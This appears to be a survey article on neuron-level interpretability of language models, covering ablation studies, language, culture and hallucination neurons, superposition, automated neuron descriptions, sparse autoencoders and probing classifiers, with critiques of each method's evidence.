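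For grammatical number, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) had causal evidence from the start. They found neurons involved in subject-verb agreement by ablating neurons in an LSTM and selecting those whose removal made the model switch its prediction, as Sajjad and colleagues describe. Lakretz and colleagues also used a linear probe with an L2 penalty (on the squared weights), which shares weight among correlated neurons, to find groups that carry number together. The two searches complement each other, because removing one neuron at a time can miss neurons whose function others can take over.

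### Word classes in translation models

Dalvi and colleagues studied how many neurons it takes to represent different attributes in LSTM translation models for English, French and German, and in LSTM language models trained on the same source sentences. The attributes included parts of speech, finer grammatical categories, and types of meaning such as locations and months.

Some neurons look easy to interpret. In the English–French model, one was most active on the names of months, although "presidential" was also among its top ten words. Another responded to negation and a third to numbers. Neuron 1902 had high positive activation on third-person present-tense verbs such as "supports" and high negative activation on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". Bau and colleagues found a similar "switch neuron" for tense in translation models. Sajjad and colleagues report that Bau's team could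 change translations from present to past tense by manipulating neurons of this kind.

Dalvi and colleagues compared attributes by counting how many neurons made up the top 25% of the probe's total weight for each label. Months needed only a couple of neurons. Full stops, German postpositions, and adverbs such as "when" and "where" needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, and locations were also spread across many neurons. They describe this as a difference between closed classes, which rarely gain new members, and open classes, which often do.

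The result for months may only reflect word identity. There are only twelve months, and a probe can pick out twelve words using a few neurons that respond to those words, even if no neuron represents months as a category. Word identity is also a strong predictor of labels in these data. For English parts of speech, choosing each word's most frequent label gives 91.6% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the probe on the translation model.

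Many neurons were tied to more than one label. Some ranked highly for all forms of adjectives, others only for comparatives or superlatives. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But the labels themselves form a hierarchy, since every comparative is an adjective. A neuron that helps identify adjectives in general could rank highly for both labels even if the model represented no such hierarchy.

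Dalvi and colleagues also retrained the probe on small subsets of neurons. It labelled English parts of speech with 89.1% accuracy using the top 10% of the translation model's neurons, and 80.6% using the bottom 10%. For the language model, the figures were 85.8% and 62.4%. The translation model seems to spread the information more evenly across its neurons. They acknowledge that this difference could come from the architecture, since the translation model processed each sentence in both directions and the language model in only one.

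Finally, they removed neurons from the translation models themselves, using a ranking that requires no labels. They trained three models on different parts of the data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They measured the effect with BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Several of the top neurons responded to a word's position in the sentence, and others to conjunctions, determiners or punctuation.

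Removing neurons chosen for parts of speech or types of meaning did less damage than removing those at the top of the label-free ranking, but more than removing those at the bottom. These results show which neurons matter for translation in general, but not whether the model uses the month neuron to translate months, because mistakes with months would barely affect a score for the whole test set.

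### Where the neurons are

Sajjad and colleagues find a rough pattern across studies like these. Neurons for the forms of words tend to be in the lower and middle layers, and neurons for syntax in the higher ones. Durrani and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in both LSTMs and transformers, but also large differences between models. Linguistic neurons were spread across the network in BERT, but were mostly in a few layers in XLNet, a transformer that predicts words one after another. Further training on other tasks moved these neurons to lower layers in XLNet and RoBERTa, but not in BERT.

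Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, searched Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter transformer, for neurons that help to determine the part of speech of the *next* word. They found some in all 32 layers, with more informative ones in later layers. Given which of these neurons contributed most to a prediction, a classifier identified the part of speech correctly about 73% of the time in the first five layers and 92% in the last five. This need not conflict with the survey, because the form of a word already in the input is available from the first layer, while the next word has to be predicted.

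Saki Norouzi and colleagues used integrated gradients to find feed-forward neurons that contributed strongly to the prediction, then kept those that appeared unevenly across nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Disabling all 5,228 of them, 1.1% of the feed-forward neurons, changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled. The rate for the selected neurons was 59.2% for adjectives and 22.3% for nouns.

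These neurons matter for the predictions, but random neurons are a weak comparison because nobody selected them for their influence on the output. A better comparison would use neurons that are just as influential but show no preference for a part of speech. The experiment also disabled the neurons for all four categories together, so it can't show that the model needs the "verb neurons" for verbs in particular.

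### Languages

The LAPE score of Tang and colleagues (2024) selects neurons that are active mainly on text in one or a few languages. Testing whether the model depends on these neurons for those languages requires removing them, which Yin and colleagues did for programming languages. Their full results are worse for the method than the Python and JavaScript results alone suggest. Removing a language's neurons did not damage that language the most in any of the five cases. Without its "Java neurons", the model's success rate on Java rose from 49.4% to 51.5%. Removing the "Go neurons" lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points on Go but by 6.8 on C++.

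Removing 14,304 neurons that the method classed as language-agnostic, about 1% of the total, reduced the success rate to zero in every language. But this set was at least five times as large as any of the language-specific sets, so comparing the effects of removing them isn't quite fair.

Yin and colleagues then selected neurons with their own gradient-based score, and removing these sharply lowered performance on the intended language. Llama-3.1-8B therefore does seem to have neurons specialised for programming languages, though LAPE was a poor way to find them. The number of such neurons is less certain. The gradient-based method assigned 4,656 to Python and only 315 to Go, but Yin and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the score's bias towards languages that produce stronger activations.

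### Facts and cultures

Dai and colleagues (2022) studied individual facts rather than broad attributes. They used integrated gradients, Sajjad and colleagues explain, to find the feed-forward neurons in BERT that contributed most when the model expressed a particular fact. In Yamamoto and colleagues' summary, the method found a few "knowledge neurons" in the deep layers. Dai and colleagues could update or erase a fact by manipulating these neurons.

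Suppressing a neuron provides more than correlational evidence, but it leaves the neuron's label uncertain. Suppose suppressing a neuron stops a model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The neuron may be specific to this fact, or it may be involved in facts about France, capital cities, or any answer that is a place name. To distinguish these possibilities, one would have to suppress the neuron and then ask the model about French rivers and the capital of Japan.

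Yamamoto and colleagues ran more of these checks for knowledge about cultures. They selected neurons using questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries, then tested how masking those neurons affected answers to questions about education, family and holidays. In a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, masking 8,087 neurons lowered accuracy on the new topics from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Masking the same number of random neurons gave 63.6%. Masking the selected neurons changed scores on reading and paraphrasing tests little. The drop on the culture questions was similarly large in all six models they studied.

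It is less clear that the neurons are specific to culture. The reading and paraphrasing tests give the model everything it needs in the prompt, but the culture questions require it to recall facts. Neurons that help recall any kind of fact would produce the same contrast. On commonsense questions, which also require recall, masking the neurons lowered accuracy significantly more than masking random ones in five of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 52.0%. Yamamoto and colleagues note that some of the commonsense questions concern culture, which may explain part of the drop. Questions on a subject such as chemistry would have separated the two possibilities better.

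Yamamoto and colleagues also looked more closely at the top-ranked neuron in Gemma. It contributed positively on only 29% of the questions that the model answered correctly with reasonable confidence, and these came from different countries and topics. They conclude that the neuron encodes particular pieces of knowledge rather than acting as a general signal that a question is about culture.

They also selected neurons for individual countries. Across the six models, masking the neurons for Mexico lowered accuracy most on questions about Mexico (average rank 1.17 among the 16 countries) and next most on questions about Spain (3.83). This is better evidence for the label than a drop in the overall score, because accuracy fell most on questions about the labelled country. The pattern was less clear on questions about etiquette.

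Namazifard and Galke (2025) searched for culture neurons using CAPE, an adaptation of LAPE, and found most of them in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues later found culture neurons mainly in the lower and middle feed-forward layers. They could not reproduce the CAPE result on Gemma, and removing the neurons CAPE selected had a negligible effect on the model's answers. They suggest that CAPE may pick out neurons that respond to wording typical of a culture. The two studies also measured success differently, one by how well the model predicted text and the other by how well it answered questions, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

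### Hallucinations

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported neurons that predict whether a model is about to hallucinate, that is, to give a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Unlike attributes such as tense, the falsehood isn't in the text the model reads, so these neurons presumably respond to something that tends to accompany a wrong answer, such as an unfamiliar name.

Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of feed-forward neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. They scored each neuron by its activation times the length of its output vector, then trained a sparse linear classifier on these scores. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) describes this result and tests how far it extends.

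Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the procedure on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and in six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.783 in the area where the classifier was trained and 0.563 in other areas. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually gave correct answers higher scores than wrong ones.

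Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that hallucination mechanisms differ between areas. The low scores show that the detector doesn't transfer, but the tasks also differ in format. The code and moral tests have two possible answers. If a model's mistakes are mostly "yes" in one and "no" in the other, a classifier that has only learned to recognise the answer will be systematically wrong when moved from one test to the other. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.70 one way and 0.72 the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice.

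Different lists of neurons don't necessarily imply different mechanisms. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained classifiers on the same data with different seeds, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either of two classifiers were selected by both. If several neurons are near-duplicates, a sparse classifier may select a different one each time.

They also changed the neurons' activations in three of the models, using 200 questions per area. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and tripling their activations had even less effect. Gao and colleagues had reported that scaling the neurons did change behaviour, but they measured how readily the model complied with requests rather than whether its answers were true. On current evidence, these neurons can help detect wrong answers within one kind of task,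 but there is little reason to think switching them off would prevent the mistakes.

### How few neurons are enough?

The most convincing single neurons come from recurrent networks. They track something with a few simple states, such as whether a quotation is open or whether a review is positive. Studies of larger transformers mostly report sets of hundreds or thousands of neurons, which make up a small percentage only because the models are so large. The percentages are also hard to compare because studies differ in which neurons they count. Saki Norouzi and colleagues count 458,752 neurons in Llama 3, all in the feed-forward layers. Yin and colleagues count about 1.5 million in a model of the same size because they include the attention modules.

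Closed word classes seem to need fewer neurons than open ones, but the number also depends on the model and how it was trained. For grammatical attributes, Sajjad and colleagues report that two neurons in fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, do as well as up to 35 in BERT. They also describe work by Li and colleagues, who found specialised neurons for word frequency in word vectors. When training included dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, more neurons duplicated the same information. Dalvi and colleagues (2020) classed 85% of neurons in pretrained transformers as redundant. A short list of neurons may therefore be enough to identify an attribute even when many others would do nearly as well.

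Early work rarely provided causal evidence. Of the twelve types of method that Sajjad and colleagues compare, only ablation and knowledge attribution connect a neuron to the model's predictions. More recent studies usually intervene on neurons, but a drop in performance after removing the selected neurons is weak support for their label unless the model keeps its other abilities. The experiments on individual countries come closest to meeting this standard, and Yin and colleagues' gradient-based score also meets a version of it. The same kind of test counted against LAPE's programming-language neurons.

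## Does a neuron's label describe everything it responds to?

A neuron's label can be too narrow, leaving out things the neuron responds to, or too broad, covering things it ignores. Our invented "-ed" neuron shows both errors. If we label it "past tense" and count only activations above 1.0, the label leaves out "hundred" and wrongly includes "went". The passages that activate a neuron most strongly rarely reveal either error, because they leave out its weaker activations and the words that don't activate it.

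### One neuron, three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron seemed to represent different things depending on which dataset they used. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT, and the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. When they used 58,645 Wikipedia sentences instead, the top sentences began with dates ("On 15 September 1940") and described events. In a collection of online novels, the top sentences described someone taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

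The neurons in this study are the 768 coordinates of a single vector, which BERT computes at a marker placed before each sentence. Researchers often use this vector to represent the whole sentence. To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested randomly chosen neurons and random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 coordinates. Two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the top ten for a neuron or direction or ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

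So the patterns are mostly real, but neurons show them no more often than arbitrary directions do. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's representations. We can picture each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with a neuron's activation as the point's position along one axis. Each text collection occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its position. The Quora questions furthest along an axis are therefore in a different region from the sentences from novels furthest along it, and the two groups may have nothing in common.

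That explains why the patterns differ between collections. The explanation for why patterns appear at all is that BERT puts similar sentences close together. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets overlapped by 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so it is hard to say how much this closeness contributes to the patterns.

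A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many different neurons. One question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed those sentences. Some of it came from the annotators, who differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns: one found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 23 in 24.

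Some neurons did track something more general. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed this trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, though almost none would by chance. The tokens that showed it most often were the double quotation mark and common words like "can", "is" and "are", which reveal little about a sentence's topic.

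The study's implications for feed-forward neurons are less clear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that we should expect single coordinates to be meaningful only where the architecture treats them separately. A feed-forward layer does this because it passes each neuron's value through a fixed function on its own. The running vector between layers, however, could be rotated, and the reverse rotation applied to the weights that read it, which would completely change its coordinates but not the model's behavior. This argument would explain why coordinates of BERT's sentence vector do no better than random directions. It also suggests that feed-forward neurons might do better, although they can have mixed meanings for another reason.

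### Five features in two neurons

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space, though Elhage and colleagues say they have no fully satisfactory definition of the term.

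Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent five unrelated features. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in the plane, with equal angles of 72 degrees between neighbours. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, the activations are the cosine and the sine of its angle:

| Feature present | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0° | 1 | 0 |
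| Names of months | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Negation | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Sport | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Prices | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds positively to French, months and prices. Its top passages would all be French, so a researcher would probably call it a French neuron, but that label would be too narrow. In a collection without French, the top passages would be about months and prices. If the collection also lacked prices, it would look like a month neuron. A narrow collection can therefore produce a misleading label even if the neuron behaves consistently.

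The model can still tell the five features apart. To measure how strongly months are present, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the "months" row and adds the results. If only a month is present, this gives 1 for months, and the same calculation with the other rows gives 0.31 for French and negation, the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 for sport and prices. If the later neurons subtract 0.31 and set negative values to zero, only the result for months is above zero.

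This goes wrong when French and negation occur together. The activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which gives scores of 0.19 for French, 0.19 for negation and 0.62 for months. After the subtraction, the model fails to detect either feature that is present and detects a month that isn't there. The more often features occur together, the more this matters. If each feature independently occurs in one text in ten, 8% of texts contain two or more. If each occurs in one text in a hundred, 0.1% do.

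Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks on artificial data to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so two features in a real model, which has larger layers, could interfere with each other much less than in our example.

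It is harder to establish whether real models do this on a large scale, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that neurons must be polysemantic when there are more features than neurons, because the features can't all have their own neuron. Some features still could, and the toy networks contained both polysemantic neurons and neurons that responded to a single feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

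A neuron can be polysemantic even when there is no superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two as related but different. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents only two features, which lie along the diagonals of the plane. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

### Letting a language model write the labels

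A large model has too many neurons for people to read the top passages of each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do it for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. A second model, the simulator, used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Correlation ignores scale, so a description can get a perfect score of 1 if the predictions rise and fall in proportion to the actual activations.

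Most descriptions scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting.

A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly or that the neuron has no short description, and both seem to happen. Human descriptions were better than GPT-4's but also scored low. Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in activation space that were easier to describe than neurons, adjusting each direction so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that these directions scored 0.718 on average in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. This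 fits the idea that features are directions that don't line up with neurons, but it isn't independent evidence, because the search was designed to raise the score.

A label can also score highly when part of it is wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the score came from only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score will reflect the error only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

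Huang and colleagues therefore tested for each error separately. Roughly 1,700 neurons (about 0.6% of the total) had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and they used 300 of these. To check whether a label was too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. The neurons activated on 64% of these sentences (the *precision* of the labels). To check whether a label was too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. The labels covered 50% of that text (the *recall*). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, and labels paired with random neurons scored zero.

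A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, activated on 1959 but not 2003. A third, labelled as a reflexive-pronoun neuron, responded to "themselves" but not "herself".

The test is stricter than Bills and colleagues' claim that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's *top* activations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the text the labels missed may have activated the neurons only slightly. The same rule makes the other error look worse, because a neuron that fails on "Thursday" doesn't respond to it even weakly. They also found almost no relation between the original score and F1 (a correlation of −0.1). All 300 neurons had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a strong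 relation would be unlikely in such a narrow range, but one can't use the score to tell which of these high-scoring labels are accurate.

Some of these errors come from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers lasagne. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron doesn't respond to question marks, whether the label is correct depends on how it is read. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

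Researchers have since developed many other ways to evaluate descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey them in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and see a growing demand for causal tests. They list ten studies that compare a simulator's predictions with real activations, but only three that intervene on the model to check the description. They also object that a simulator may predict activations well more because it is good at spotting patterns than because the description is good. Most methods for describing neurons still give each neuron a single description, so they can't describe a polysemantic neuron correctly.

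Human judges avoid the problem with simulators, but they cost money and make mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer vision study, budgeted about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and description. With three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, the expected error in the estimated correlation was 20% to 25%, depending on the method for combining ratings. Only fairly large differences between two descriptions would therefore show up reliably.

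### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the reason that neurons are hard to label, a natural response is to look for the features' own directions. *Sparse autoencoders* try to find them without labelled data. An autoencoder is a small, separate network that turns a model's activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = TopK(Wx + b)

x′ = Dz + c

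The entries of z are called *latents*. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to bring x′ as close as possible to x. Each latent has its own column in D, which is a direction in the model's space, so the autoencoder has to rebuild every vector from only a few of many directions. In our pentagon, an autoencoder with five latents could learn one direction for each feature. It would then need only one latent for a text about months, whereas the original layer uses both neurons.

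The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can test autoencoders on artificial data whose features are known. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) followed an earlier experiment by Sharkey and colleagues and packed 512 invented features into 256 dimensions, with about five present at a time. The autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly if they had enough latents and a suitable penalty on activity. This shows that the method works when the data consist of sparse features in superposition.

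Researchers often judge autoencoders trained on real models by having a language model describe the latents and scoring the descriptions. Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores would be lower for a transformer that had learned nothing. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before its first training step. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. Researchers also use random networks as a baseline for probes.

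They trained autoencoders on the running vector at various layers, with 64 times as many latents as the vector has coordinates and 32 of them active at a time. For pythia-1b, that means 131,072 latents per layer. Llama-3.1-70B wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each autoencoder. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked, and it classified, from the description, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

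In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Random versions did worse relative to trained ones in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token occurred. The scoring method can therefore give low scores when there is nothing consistent to describe. But a random transformer gives the word "papers" the same initial vector every time, so there is still something consistent to describe.

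The scores missed a difference between the latents of random and trained models. In one random model, a latent responded to the word "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders", and another responded to "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. It rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models. Only trained models had many latents that responded to a variety of tokens and still had an accurate description.

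There is evidence that autoencoders find structure in trained models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. But the newer result from Heap and colleagues undermines the argument that a high average score shows training has taught the model those features. For example, a latent that responds only to "papers" can be labeled accurately even in a model that has learned nothing.

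Another way to judge the latents is to test whether they detect a known attribute as well as a simple probe does, as Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Smith and colleagues (2025) did. Feldhus and Kopf report that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes in the work of Smith and colleagues. This counts against the idea that autoencoders break a representation down into the concepts people care about, since some latent should then do about as well as the probe. However, the comparison favours the probe, which is trained on labelled examples of the attribute, while the autoencoder is trained without labels. An autoencoder may still be useful for discovering attributes that nobody has thought of labelling, which a probe can't do.

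### The case for keeping neurons

An autoencoder also has the disadvantage of being a second network, whose latents depend on how it was trained. Biderman and colleagues note that autoencoders that start from different random numbers can learn different features. Their reconstructions are also inexact, so a result about latents may leave out part of what the model computes. A feed-forward neuron is part of the model itself, so its activation is exact and a researcher can set it to zero without training anything.

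Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, list neurons that activate for specific concepts among the findings of interpretability research. Elhage and colleagues also say that some neurons correspond cleanly to features, though they think this is rare in large language models.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that neurons can be useful even when their labels are bad. They took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the model answered 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations separated the relevant words from other words worked far better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds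 of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

This suggests using neurons in groups and for a particular task, without expecting any of them to have one meaning everywhere. For example, Yao and colleagues showed what the ten plural detectors in pythia-1b do in sentences like "The guard near the doctors". That finding would still be true if the same neurons also responded to Python code or the names of football clubs, but the label "plural detector" would then be too narrow. The only way to find out whether they do is to test them on many other kinds of text.

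## How does a probe show what information a model retains?

A probe takes a whole representation as input, so it can find information that a search for attribute neurons would miss. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers compiled a long list of the information in models' activations.

### The procedure

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a formal definition. A trained model f turns an input x into an output, and f_l(x) is the representation it produces on the way, at layer l. A probe g takes this representation and predicts a label z, such as a word's part of speech:

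g: f_l(x) → z

The researcher runs the model f on inputs with known labels and saves the representations, then trains the probe g on some of these examples and tests it on the rest. The weights of f stay frozen, so only the probe learns from the labels. Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy on the test examples. Belinkov points out that this accuracy depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model and its training data.

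Lasri and colleagues instead reported how much uncertainty the probe removes, which is a lower bound on the information in the representation. If half the verbs in a corpus are past tense and half are present, there is one bit of uncertainty about each verb's tense. If an average of 0.2 bits remains after the probe's predictions, the representation contains at least 0.8 bits of information about tense, and a better probe might find more. If the whole bit remains, the result doesn't show whether the representation contains any information about tense.

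### From a labelled corpus to an accuracy for each layer

Suppose we want to know how well each layer of BERT represents parts of speech. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) uses labels from OntoNotes 5.0, a standard annotated corpus. The choice of labels affects the probe's accuracy, since separate labels for singular and plural nouns are harder to predict than a single label for all nouns. Wrong or inconsistent labels also lower the accuracy.

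BERT cuts some words into several tokens, each with its own vector. We can average these vectors, keep one of them, or treat every token as a separate example. The last option counts long and rare words more than once.

We also have to decide which layers the probe reads. The simplest design is to train a separate probe on each layer. Tenney and colleagues instead let the probe for layer l read a weighted mixture of layers 0 to l, because information about a word may be spread over several layers and BERT may discard some of it higher up. Accuracy can fall from one layer to the next when each probe reads a single layer, but with the mixture it should only rise or stay level, unless the probe overfits.

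A probe's results also depend on its type, the penalty on its weights and how we divide the data. For example, if "cabinet" is a noun in both the training and the test examples, the probe can label it correctly by memorizing the word.

Plain accuracy gives common labels more weight than rare ones, while *balanced accuracy* weights all labels equally by averaging the accuracy for each one. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) report that a probe at layer 9 of a speech model identified the speech sound with 76.4% accuracy but 70.3% balanced accuracy.

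Tenney and colleagues found that a probe at layer 0 of BERT, where it can rely only on the word itself, already labeled 89% of parts of speech correctly. If a probe at a later layer reached 97%, the gain of eight points would be a better measure of what BERT does with context than the full 97%, since most of those labels can be predicted without context. That gain would mean that context had removed nearly three quarters of the errors.

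### Ten questions about a sentence vector

Some early probing studies tested vectors that represent a whole sentence. Adi and colleagues (2017) asked, among other things, whether such a vector encodes the sentence's length and which words it contains. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, extended this to ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They used these tasks to compare LSTMs and convolutional networks that had been trained for different purposes, such as translation.

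Most of the work went into preventing shortcuts. Long sentences tend to have deep parse trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences in a way that removed this correlation. For the task of identifying the tense of the main verb, no verb form appeared as the target in both the training and the test data. They also measured how far a classifier could get if it knew only which words were in the sentence:

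| Task | Always the most common label | Words alone | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 77.7% | 85.0% |
| Number of the subject | 50.0% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Number of the object | 50.0% | 64.0% | 86.5% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9% | 24.1% | 84.0% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 50.0% | 49.5% | 98.0% |

An automatic parser produced the labels for the tense, number and depth tasks. The upper bound for each task is the share of 200 labels that one of the researchers judged correct.

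The classifier did well on tense even though it had never seen the target verbs, because the verbs in a sentence usually agree in tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the sentence. This also helps to explain why averaging a sentence's word vectors worked very well on tense. An average ignores word order, and it did no better than chance at detecting swapped words. A high score on the tense task therefore doesn't show that an encoder has identified the main verb. The remaining 4.8% of sentences, about 480 in the test set, would be a much better test of whether it has.

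### Does BERT process language in a fixed order?

Older language software worked in stages, first labelling parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, then working out its meaning. Tenney and colleagues used eight probing tasks to find out whether the layers of BERT follow a similar order. One of their measures starts from the gain Δ(l), which is how much the probe's score improves when it can also read layer l. The *expected layer* is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

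expected layer = Σ l × Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

If a probe scores 0.80 at layer 0 and 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 at layers 1, 2 and 3, the gains are 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The expected layer is then (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05)/0.15, or about 1.3. For another task with scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, the expected layer is 2.4. The other measure is the average layer number weighted by how much the probe uses each layer when it can read all of them.

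In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first by both measures, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version showed the same general order.

The measures give the same order but place the information in different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the probes drew most heavily on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model resolves many examples in early layers using simple cues, and harder ones in later layers. Information about meaning was generally spread across the whole network, so an average layer is a poor summary of where it is.

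Individual sentences could depart from this order. In a baseball report that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified Toronto as a place. They reclassified it as an organisation, the team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". The word's classification as a team seems to have depended on its semantic role, which comes later in the usual order.

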